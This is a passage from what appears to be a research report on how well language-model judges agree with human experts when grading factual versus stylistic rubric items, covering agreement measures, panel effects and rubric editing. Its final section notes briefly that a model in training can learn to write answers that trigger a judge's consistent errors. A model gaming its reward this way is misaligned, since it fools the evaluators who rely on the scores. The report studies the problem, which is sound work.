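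Other studies of human raters also give mixed results. For answers about diabetic kidney disease, *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* reports a single-rater ICC of 0.647 for accuracy and 0.552 for empathy. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, which covers questions from autistic patients, the ICC was slightly higher for empathy (0.863) than for correctness (0.831). For emergency-care answers, *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* found almost no agreement on any criterion, with an ICC of −0.175 for empathy and professionalism and 0.021 for completeness, even though most ratings were favourable.

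*Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, nevertheless reports that they consistently agree more closely with clinicians on concrete criteria than on empathy or perceived harm. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), correlations between judges and experts range from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with the low values concentrated in open-ended counselling and complex clinical texts.

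The type of conversation may explain part of the conflict. A kind sentence and a polite tone may satisfy graders of a short answer about eye drops, but a counselling response can include the same kind sentence and then give advice that ignores what the person just said. The maternal-health experts' low agreement on communication and the judges' good results on tone in *RUBRICEVAL* also come from very different tasks.

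### The view of the person who wanted support

The best evidence on whether experts and support seekers agree comes from one of the datasets used by Kumar and colleagues. The people who had described their problems also rated how far the replies made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen and cared for. Across these six questions, their agreement with crowdworkers had a median kappa of 0.33, compared with only 0.11 for their agreement with experts. A judge that matches experts may therefore be a poor guide to how the support seeker felt.

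Kumar and colleagues caution that politeness may have raised both the seekers' and the crowdworkers' ratings. The seekers mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale, and kappa falls when one group rates everything higher than the other. The kappa of 0.11 could therefore understate how much experts and seekers agree about which replies are better.

None of the experts or judges in *CounselBench* had asked the questions themselves. Li and colleagues chose the most upvoted suitable therapist answer to each question, which gives an indirect sign of what the forum's readers liked. The experts gave these answers the lowest average scores for both empathy and overall quality. However, the readers had voted only among human answers, so they might also have preferred the models' answers if they had seen them.

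Some medical studies collect ratings from patients. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians rated empathy in a well-known 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and physicians, while a 2024 study asked 64 patients. The patients gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and physicians most often ranked the same system first, although individual physicians disagreed widely about single answers (ICC = 0.109).

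Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) report in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that participants reliably identified replies that followed expert criteria as more expressive of empathy. But recipients felt less heard and validated when a reply was attributed to AI than when a comparable one was attributed to a person. A grader who sees only the words of a reply cannot account for that difference.

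## How much of the difference comes from the way agreement is measured?

The choice of measure can create a gap between factual and stylistic items as large as most published gaps, and it can also hide a real one. Published figures rarely show how much of a given difference comes from measurement, but at least some of the difference remains after a careful comparison. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* finds that model judges still fall further short on the subjective rubrics when they and the human raters are scored against the same reference.

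### Items that nearly every answer passes

Two pairs of graders can agree on the same share of items and still have very different kappas. In the made-up example below, each pair grades 100 items and disagrees on 14.

| | Each grader marks 50% as met | Each grader marks 90% as met |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "met" | 43 | 83 |
| Both mark "not met" | 43 | 3 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 86% |
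| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Graders who each mark 90% of items as met would agree on 82% of them by chance, compared with 50% for graders who mark half as met. That leaves little room to do better than chance, so kappa falls to 0.22.

Equally careful graders could produce both columns. Suppose each grader marks about 7.6% of items wrong, at random. Their marks will look like the first column if half the items are really met, and like the second if 97% are.

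Current models write fluently, so graders are likely to pass most items about clarity or grammar. If they pass only half of the items about clinical details, kappa will be lower on style even if style is no harder to grade. But a higher pass rate doesn't always have this effect. In the Chinese benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the pass rates for generic and case-specific items (60.2% and 38.8%) are about equally far from 50%, so two graders who marked at those rates would agree by chance on about 52% of items of either kind.

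A low kappa is still useful when most answers get the same mark. In the second column, each grader marks ten items as not met, but only three items are on both graders' lists. These marks would be a poor way to find unclear answers, though they don't show that clarity is harder to grade than a drug dose.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa, as *LiveMedBench* does to check how consistently its physicians rate. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items marked as met. Chance agreement is therefore 50% when p is 50% but only 18% when p is 90%, so lopsided verdicts raise AC1 but lower kappa. For example, annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered yes to an item called "Complete" in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846.

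Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 for general use. Their three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities, and agreed on 84.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.042 and an AC1 of 0.881. But the evaluators labelled four, zero and six trials as community trials, and the published figures imply that only one trial got that label from two of them. Kappa was low because the evaluators almost never agreed on which trials belonged to the rarer class.

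AC1 can overstate how well a judge agrees with an expert. If an expert marks 90% of items as met and a judge marks all of them as met without reading the answers, kappa is 0 but AC1 is about 0.89. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case where two raters agree only on the common verdict, and kappa is negative while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. Switching from kappa to AC1 can therefore change whether factual or stylistic items show more agreement, even when the marks stay the same.

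### Scores bunched at the top of the scale

Scales with several levels have a similar problem when most answers get the top scores. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *DischargeBench*, test how well language models explain to patients what they need to know before leaving hospital. Each model talks to a simulated patient based on a real hospital record. A model judge, Gemma-4-31B, then rates the conversation from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

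- naturalness, which covers flow and repetition
- responsiveness to the patient's questions, concerns and emotions
- clarity, which includes avoiding jargon
- clinical relevance, or whether the advice is medically valid

Two emergency physicians each rated 45 conversations on the same dimensions, with 20 in common. The next table shows rank correlation, which measures how similarly raters order the conversations, and AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

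| | Rank correlation, physicians | Rank correlation, judge and physicians | AC2, physicians | AC2, judge and physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Responsiveness | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Clarity | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Clinical relevance | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On clarity, the physicians seem not to agree at all by one measure and to agree very well by the other. One physician gave the top mark for clarity in 42 of 45 conversations and for clinical relevance in 40. The other physician rated both about a point lower. On these two dimensions, they gave the same score only 40–55% of the time, but their scores were within one point 85–90% of the time.

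The one-point difference in strictness lowers exact agreement but doesn't affect the correlation, which is low because the scores hardly vary. The first physician gave only three of the 45 conversations less than full marks for clarity, so we would expect the 20 shared conversations to include one or two of them. The correlation depends heavily on how the second physician happened to rate those few conversations, and its 95% interval runs from −0.37 to 0.31.

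AC2 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when a judge does not distinguish between conversations. If a physician gave half the conversations a 4 and the other half a 5, a judge that gave every conversation a 5 would have an AC2 of about 0.95 with the physician. Both sets of figures fit Jang and colleagues' conclusion that the raters agreed on the overall level of quality but could not reliably rank the conversations.

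Bunching affects medical content as well as style. Clinical relevance is the closest of the four dimensions to facts, and the physicians' correlation on it was as low as on clarity. Their highest correlations were on responsiveness and naturalness, which are largely about conversational style. Twenty conversations are far too few to conclude that physicians agree more on style than on medicine, even if these correlations alone might suggest it.

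Part of the pattern may come from how much the conversations differed on each dimension. The judge's average scores for naturalness ranged from 2.42 to 4.61 across the eight models, while every GPT-5 model averaged at least 4.87 on the other three dimensions. Raters therefore had larger differences to rank on naturalness. But most models scored near the top on responsiveness, where the physicians' correlation was highest, so the spread of scores can't explain the whole pattern.

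Jang and colleagues suggest defining clarity and clinical relevance more precisely. That could reduce the difference in strictness between the physicians, but it would not make the conversations more varied. To find out whether physicians can rank conversations by clarity, researchers would also need to include some that are hard to follow.

### Different formats for facts and style

Researchers often have graders mark facts with a yes or no and rate style on a five-point scale, so comparing the two kinds of item also means comparing two formats. *DischargeBench* uses several formats, each with its own measure of agreement.

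| What the graders assessed | Format | Measure | Physicians with one another | Judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics the conversation covered | Yes or no | Kappa | 0.686 | 0.600 |
| The simulated patient's answers afterwards | Three levels | Weighted kappa | 0.815 | 0.622 |
| Whether the hospital note supports a claim | Three labels | Kappa | 0.669 | 0.574 |
| Whether a claim is clinically sound | Three levels | Weighted kappa | 0.589 | 0.412 |
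| Conversation quality, average of four dimensions | 1 to 5 | Rank correlation | 0.213 | 0.276 |

The gap between the physicians' agreement on topics (0.686) and on conversation quality (0.213) doesn't show how much agreement depends on the kind of item. The topic questions are concrete, such as whether the conversation gave the exact dosage of a new medication in the patient's note. But the two results also come from different formats, agreement measures and conversations, and mostly from different physicians.

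The grading scale alone can change how much people and models agree. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared their grades on scales with different numeric ranges and found the most agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the least on one from 0 to 10.

HealthBench's criteria are all yes-or-no items, yet its physicians often disagreed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, recommends replacing rating scales with yes-or-no checks but overstates their benefit by claiming that they remove the source of ambiguity in interpretation.

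The result of such a conversion also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Suppose one physician gives a conversation a 5 for clarity and another gives it a 4. If "clear" means a score of at least 4, both mark the item as met, but if it means a 5, they disagree.

The safety check in *DischargeBench* comes closer to a fair comparison. Three physicians gave two labels to each of 80 claims that the models had made to patients. One label was for whether the hospital note supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it, and the other was for whether the claim was clinically appropriate, questionable or harmful. The judge's shortfall was 0.095 on support in the note and 0.177 on clinical soundness.

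The judge seems to have more trouble assessing appropriateness than checking a claim against a document, but the way Jang and colleagues chose the claims may have widened the gap. Harmful claims are rare, so they added 35 that the judge had called harmful. A majority of the physicians confirmed only 17 of these as harmful, so the sample included many of the judge's false alarms. The two kappas also differ in weighting, and neither has a published interval.

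### Comparing a judge with an average

Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several experts but compare the experts with one another in pairs, as in the maternal-health study. This gives the judge an easier target. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a similar advantage on empathy by comparing it with the median expert rating.

The attenuation formula shows how large the advantage is:

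observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the reference)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that does not come from random error. If one expert's scores have reliability r, the average of k such experts' scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In this invented example, the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.90 on both fact and style items.

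| | Facts | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one expert | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Reliability of the average of three experts | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Judge's true correlation with the experts' shared view | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Observed correlation between two experts | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Observed correlation, judge with one expert | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Observed correlation, judge with the average of three | 0.82 | 0.36 |

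The judge falls 0.04 short of the human level on both facts and style when it is compared with single experts. If it is compared with the experts' average instead, it appears to beat the human level on both, and by more on style, even though it matches the experts' shared view much less closely there. Averaging raises the judge's correlation most where the experts agree least, so it can easily hide a weakness on style.

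Low reliability can also create a difference even when the judge has no weakness. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains that a correlation with noisy scores cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. With the numbers above, a perfect judge's correlation with a single expert could be at most 0.89 on facts and 0.55 on style.

The formula works well on real ratings. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated how fluently learners spoke a second language. Reliability was 0.371 for a single rater and 0.979 for the average. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average, close to the measured 0.62. Two single raters would correlate at only about 0.37, so a rater looks far more accurate when compared with the average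 than with another rater.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, comparing the judges with the average of all three raters instead of with single raters raised their correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, as the formula predicts. The new figure is above the human level of 0.474. By the same calculation, the judges' correlations on the two subjective rubrics would rise to about 0.27 and 0.32, still below the human level of about 0.36 on each.

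*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of unequal comparison. Participants worked with chatbots on three tasks, and GPT-5 scored the results. To check GPT-5's scores, three people scored 54 submissions for each task. The last column below shows an estimate, from the attenuation formula, of how well GPT-5's scores would have correlated with a single rater's.

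| Task | Two human raters | Judge with the average of three | Judge with one rater, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a target image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.44 |
| Writing a message to an employer | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.12 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.22 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and that the low values on the two writing tasks reflect subjectivity more than an unreliable judge. But when compared on the same basis, the judge probably did better than a human rater on the image task and less than half as well on the other two. This estimate is rough, because a correlation from 54 submissions has a margin of error of about ±0.25.

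Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the judge with each person separately and averaging the results, as *Judge's Verdict* does. They can also leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the others.

Correcting the figures afterwards with the formula is less reliable because the formula treats all disagreement between experts as random error. If half the experts like a warm tone and the other half find it patronising, their "shared view" is a compromise that perhaps none of them holds.

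### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would have the same experts and the same judge grade factual and stylistic items on the same answers, in the same format. The answers would need to include weak ones of both kinds. For each kind of item, the researchers would report:

- **Pass rates.** How often each grader marked items as met, or how the scores were spread over the scale. A table of the verdicts of each pair of graders is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.
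- **The human level.** This should come with the number of items that each pair of experts graded.
- **The judge's shortfall.** This should use individual experts as the reference, and the same measure as the human level.
- **Intervals.** The uncertainty in each shortfall and in the difference between the two. The calculation should treat items on the same answer as related, because one misreading can affect several of them.

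Estimating kappa precisely takes a much larger sample when graders give most items the same mark. With the invented marks at the start of this section, measuring kappa to within ±0.1 would take roughly 190 items when graders mark half as met, but nearly 800 when they mark 90% as met.

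## If model judges agree with one another, do they agree with people?

On two of the three rubrics in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, model judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. Judges also make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. Some of these apparent mistakes are defensible readings of the rubric, so judges aren't always wrong when they all depart from the human marks.

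### Why agreement looks like reliability

Developers need expert marks to compare model judges with experts, but they can compare the judges with one another at very little cost. Many therefore run several judges as a panel and treat agreement among them as a sign that the marks are sound.

Agreement among judges is good evidence that they are right if they make mistakes independently. Suppose three judges each mark 80% of yes-or-no items correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will all give the same verdict on 52% of the items, and that verdict will be right 98% of the time. If all three are instead wrong on the same 20% of items, they will always agree but be right only 80% of the time. Someone who sees only the judges' marks would put more trust in the panel with the shared errors.

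### Five judges and three people on the same answers

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee and colleagues compare five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life, in eight Indian languages. The judges are DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Everyone scored the answers on three rubrics:

- task quality, or whether the answer satisfies the constraints of the task, which graders can verify
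- linguistic acceptability, or whether a native speaker would find the language grammatical and natural
- hallucination, or whether the answer contains unsupported content

The correlations in the table are averages over pairs of graders.

| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| Two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| A judge and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
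| Judge and person, as a share of the human level | 88% | 58% | 66% |

On linguistic acceptability, two model judges agreed with each other almost exactly as much as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less, at 0.207. Similar agreement within each group therefore doesn't show that a judge could replace a human rater.

Even on task quality, the judges agreed with one another more than with people, by 0.112, about the same as on hallucination (0.110). To compare the rubrics fairly, we can use the attenuation formula from the previous section to estimate the correlation between the judges' shared view and people's shared view. It is 0.83 on task quality, 0.58 on linguistic acceptability and 0.67 on hallucination. If the judges differed from people only through random error, all three would be 1. On every rubric, then, the judges' consensus partly reflects something other than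 what people agree on, but much less so on task quality.

A qualitative comparison of health answers suggests that model judges gave credit for medical completeness, while people cared more about whether the advice was affordable, how institutions would treat the patient, and whether the answer was reassuring.

### What the angle means

Mukherjee and colleagues also express agreement as an angle. We can picture each grader's scores as an arrow. If two graders' scores rise and fall together perfectly, their arrows point the same way and the angle is 0°, while unrelated scores give an angle of 90°. The cosine of the angle is the size of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 60°. For a single rubric, the angle adds no information beyond the correlation.

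The researchers hold out one of the three people and measure how far that person and each judge are from the average of the other two.

| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 60.7° | 75.4° | 73.1° |
| Held-out person | 56.4° | 64.4° | 63.8° |
| Difference | 4.3° | 11.0° | 9.3° |

On task quality, the best single judge, at 55.3°, was slightly closer to the reference than the held-out person. On the other two rubrics, no judge was as close as a person. The judges still did much better than chance. When the researchers shuffled the human scores, the average angle was nearly 89°, and every judge beat all 500 shuffles on every rubric.

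The study also includes a warning sign that researchers can calculate before running any model, which is the number of separate directions in which the three people's scores vary. It is about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the other rubrics. This is largely another way to measure human agreement. If three raters use the scale about equally widely and each pair has the same correlation *r*, the measure equals 3 / (1 + 2*r*²). With the human correlations from the first table, the formula gives 2.07, 2.39 and 2.37. The warning sign therefore mostly shows that the judges fell furthest short on the rubrics where people agreed least.

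### Is hallucination a matter of fact?

The study classes hallucination as subjective, along with linguistic acceptability. This report treats it as closer to a factual item, because it usually depends on whether a claim is true or has a source. If we sort the rubrics into facts and style, we have to explain why the judges' shortfall on hallucination is 0.125, close to the 0.150 on linguistic acceptability and more than twice the 0.056 on task quality.

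The likely reason is that graders had no easy way to check. Under the prompt, the model judges were not allowed to browse and had to rely on general knowledge. When an answer about a local savings scheme includes an interest rate, a judge with no information about the scheme can only guess whether the rate is right. A human rater may know the rate or may also have to guess. If graders had the scheme's official leaflet, the same item could become one of the easiest to grade.

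Task quality is the study's only checkable rubric, so something else about it could also explain the result. The pattern does hold within each subject area. In health, finance and everyday life, agreement between judges and people reached 85–92% of the human level on task quality but only 49–66% on the other rubrics. Results varied much more by language. The judges' agreement with one another exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by 0.005 in Telugu.

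On a separate set of health answers, 14 judges scored clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. On average, their scores correlated at 0.180 with one another and 0.093 with the human scores. Mukherjee and colleagues treat all four rubrics as subjective, even accuracy. The released data merge the scores of 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so the judges' agreement with one another can't be compared with the annotators', which may have been very low.

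### Human-marked items from nine sets

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looks at individual mistakes across a wider range of tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch took 5,003 human-marked items from nine datasets. Two, chemistry answers and HealthBench, use yes-or-no checks. The other seven mainly use graded scales and cover learners' essays, chatbot conversations and answers to general questions.

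Three of the judges are ordinary language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Because the two kinds work so differently, we might expect them to make different mistakes.

The table shows weighted kappa for Jev and the three language models on the graded sets. To get the human level, the researchers compared each rater with the average of the other raters.

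| Set | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Answers to general questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Conversations about facts (USR Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
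| Conversations with a persona (USR PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets. Their agreement with the labels was still above the human level on four of the six sets where that level is available, and only slightly below it on a fifth. This comparison slightly favours the judges because the labels average one more rating than the human reference does.

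Model judges can agree closely with one another and also agree well with people. If the human labels contain many random errors, two accurate judges will agree with each other more than either agrees with the labels. To find out whether judges share mistakes, we have to look at the items they get wrong.

### Repeated mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each graded set, 84 in all, and checked what the three language models had answered. The models gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

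Judges would repeat some wrong answers even if they didn't share mistakes on particular items. If every judge is strict about grammar, for example, they will often give the same low mark. To estimate this effect, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. From those rates, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to match Jev's. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

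Much of this may come from items on which people disagreed. Six of the graded sets record ratings from several people, and in those sets 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. If two raters give a reply the middle mark and a third gives it the top mark, the label is the middle mark. Model judges that all choose the top mark then count as sharing an error, even though one of the three raters agreed with them.

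That explanation does not cover the ten confident errors on unanimous items. One group of such items is about whether a chatbot's reply makes good use of a given fact. For 18 sampled replies, the data contained only a placeholder indicating that there was no fact. The raters marked the item as met every time, unanimously in 17 cases. Jev marked it as not met in 16, and each language model did so in 12 or 13. The judges applied the wording literally, while the raters apparently decided that a reply should not lose credit for a missing fact. The Decider marked 16 of the 18 as met, so a model can also grade these replies as the raters did.

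Yes-or-no checks do not remove shared mistakes. On HealthBench, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with 24.8% expected if errors were independent. The physicians had been unanimous on most of these items, because the sample leaves out ties. The models repeated errors much less often than on the graded sets, but in both cases they did so at about 1.8 times the expected rate.

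The direction of the errors differed more between the two formats. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three language models scored lower than the raters on average. On HealthBench, Luna marked items as met 13.8 percentage points less often than the physicians, while Jev did so 6.2 points more often. A panel can partly cancel errors in opposite directions, as on HealthBench, but not a strictness that all its members share.

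### Grammar, cohesion and factual accuracy

The essay results would be hard to predict from a simple split between facts and style. Jev and the three language models were most accurate on cohesion, which covers organisation and the links between ideas. They matched the human label exactly for 36–45% of the essays, against a human level of 45%. They did worst on grammar, with 0.4–19% against a human level of 50%, even though grammar sounds easier to check because a grader can point to each error.

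The wording of the scales may explain the reversal. The cohesion levels mention things a grader can look for, such as a range of transitional phrases. The grammar levels differ mainly in how frequent errors are, from "throughout" to "many", "some" and "minimal". The raters had been trained to mark essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12 and probably knew how many errors counted as "some" in that group. The judges had only the scale and a note that the top level meant native-like writing.

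All four judges marked the essays too severely. When the researchers moved every one of Jev's marks up one level, its exact agreement across all traits rose from 13.4% to 50.4%, about the same as the human level of 51.4%. Jev also ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did, so its low agreement came mostly from where it placed the levels. The Decider reached 51.0% in one of its formats without any adjustment. Its published training sources do not include these essays, and the researchers found no other explanation for the result.

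Contrary to expectation, judges did better on style than on facts in two other sets, and the difference was even clearer. On the assistant replies, the judges' weighted kappa with the human labels was 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity but only 0.16 to 0.30 for correctness. On the general questions, Jev was wrong on 59% of the items about factual accuracy but on fewer than 20% of those about formality or the amount of information.

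The human labels for facts are questionable in both sets. The correctness labels for the assistant replies had a correlation of 0.94 with overall helpfulness, so the annotators may have been rating how much they liked the reply. On the general questions, two of three crowd workers gave the top mark for accuracy to an answer that said an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges gave it a lower mark, and the language models' explanations identified this claim as false. When the judges agree with one another but not with people here, the people may have missed an error. That would be a less likely explanation if the human marks came from electrical engineers.

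Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory because they developed it after seeing the errors. For most of the graded sets, they also gave the judges versions of the rubrics that they had written themselves, while the raters had the original instructions. A fairer test would give untrained people the same wording as the judges. If those people made the same "mistakes", the rubric would be the likely cause.

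Judges may share fewer mistakes when the standard is clearer. Three strong judges mostly made different errors on the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, which leaves out ambiguous items. However, the two studies measured overlap too differently for a direct comparison.

### The limits of a larger panel

Averaging several judges' scores removes errors that differ from judge to judge but not errors they share. The next table gives the correlations for panels in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, converted from the published angles. As before, the reference is the average of two people's scores.

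| | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Two judges were enough to outperform a single person on task quality, but five were not enough on either of the other rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of such judges, of any size, would be enough on those two. Their projection assumes that each extra judge adds about 0.6 times as much benefit as the one before, but the benefits of averaging normally shrink more slowly than that.

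The usual formula for averages implies that about ten judges as similar to one another as these five would match a single person on hallucination. On linguistic acceptability, even a very large panel would be close to the human level, but these figures are too rough to show whether it would be above or below.

Ten models matching one person is still a low standard. By the same formula, the average of ten people would correlate at about 0.68 with the reference on hallucination, compared with about 0.45 for the ten judges. Adding more people would keep bringing their average closer to the view that people share, whereas adding more judges would bring theirs closer to the judges' shared view, which only partly matches people's.

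Rao and Callison-Burch also found little benefit from panels. The middle verdict of four judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge on each set. They also tested using a decision model for items where its confidence was high and a language model for the rest. This saved money, but with the cheaper language models it improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cutoff with hindsight.

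More expensive models were not independent judges either. When the researchers replaced each of the three language models with a more expensive one from the same company, the new judges repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. On the health answers in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores had judges from two different companies.

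Human-marked examples seem more promising, but the evidence for them is weaker. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave Sarvam-M, an Indian language model, up to three of these examples per rubric, its correlation with the human marks on the health answers rose from 0.106 to 0.184. The same method raised another model's correlation from 0.124 to 0.166 but barely changed a third's. All these correlations are low, and without a measure of how well human raters agree with one another, we can't tell how much room for improvement there was.

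### Rewriting the items that judges dispute

If judges disagree because a rubric is vague, developers might be able to improve it without asking people for more marks. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea on news summaries, HealthBench items and chatbot conversations. They used five judges from three companies and kept the human marks out of the editing process:

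1. An editor model split each rubric into smaller clauses. For HealthBench, they used the 34 shared criteria as they were.
2. The judges marked a set of development examples against each clause, and the researchers ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed.
3. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, using the contested examples and the judges' reasons. It changed at most half of the clauses for each quality the rubric measured.
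4. For comparison, the editor also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha was also 0.074 higher than after the random edits, so choosing the disputed clauses made a difference. But the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau (how similarly two graders rank the answers), changed by only −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

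Suppose, for example, that a clause asks whether a summary "covers the main points", and three of the five judges expect it to mention the background. The editor rewrites the clause so that the summary only has to cover the outcome, and all five judges now agree. But the editor can't tell from the procedure which reading the experts prefer. If they wanted the background as well, the rewrite has moved three judges away from them.

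Despite this result, the extra agreement among the judges may still have had some value. If it came entirely from a reduction in random error, the average of the five judges would have gained only about 0.01 in agreement with the experts, because averaging had already removed most of that error. A gain of that size is well within the interval. A larger gain is unlikely, though, and the judges agreed slightly better with the experts when they used the rubric with random edits (0.516) than when they used the one with targeted edits (0.494).

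The other two datasets showed no clear benefit. On HealthBench, agreement among the judges fell by 0.012 and macro F1 against the physicians fell by 0.023. On the conversations, agreement among the judges rose by 0.027, which was below the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance, and agreement with people hardly changed. Han and Kim average the results over the qualities in each dataset, so we can't tell whether clarification helped more on factual items than on stylistic ones.

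### Dropping the items that judges dispute

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses the same signal but removes disputed items instead of rewriting them. Each item gets a score of (*a* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of answers that the judges marked and *a* is the number on which they all agreed. For example, if the judges were unanimous on 17 of 20 answers, the item would score 18/22, or about 0.82, and pass a cutoff of 0.80. The method needs at least three judges and no human marks.

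On a benchmark called JudgmentBench, this raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, although fewer items remained.

This is compatible with the results on shared errors, because disagreement among judges is more informative than agreement. If three judges split on a yes-or-no item, at least one must contradict the human label, so an item that often splits the judges cannot have very high average agreement with people. If the judges are unanimous, they may all be right or all be wrong. Dropping disputed items therefore removes some errors that we know are there but leaves the shared ones.

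Substantial errors remained on JudgmentBench. The judges marked 56–63% of items as met, while people marked 47%, and *CalibratedRubric* reports that filtering did not fully remove this mismatch. An item's score correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well the judges agreed with people on it.

The higher kappa does not mean the judges got better at grading any particular item. Suppose a rubric has 60 items on facts, which a judge marks correctly 90% of the time, and 40 on tone, which it marks correctly 65% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If the filter removes 30 of the tone items at random, accuracy rises to 86%, although the judge is no better at assessing tone. The new score would also reflect the tone of the answers much less. Han and Kim avoided this problem by keeping the disputed clauses, but their judges' grades came no closer to the experts' grades.

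## What does disagreement on subjective items do to a training reward?

When graders disagree on stylistic items, the training signal about style gets weaker and the reward for everything, including facts, gets noisier. Random errors mostly just slow training, because they average out over many answers. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because a model can learn to write answers that trigger them. Factual items have consistent errors too, but stylistic items may be more vulnerable to this because the same few stylistic items appear in many rubrics.

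### From verdicts to a reward

A rubric reward is a weighted average of the judge's verdicts. If v is 1 for an item that the judge marks as met and 0 for any other, and the weights w add up to 1, then for n items

reward = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Let z be the true state of an item, again 1 for met and 0 for not met. The judge marks an unmet item as met with probability a (the false-met rate) and a met item as not met with probability b (the false-not-met rate). The average verdict is then a for unmet items and 1 − b for met ones, which gives one formula for both:

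expected verdict = a + (1 − a − b)z

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for programs that check maths answers. Errors add noise and also shrink the difference in average reward between meeting an item and missing it, by a factor of 1 − a − b. A judge that is wrong 25% of the time in both directions halves that difference. If a and b add up to 1, the verdict gives no information about the answer.

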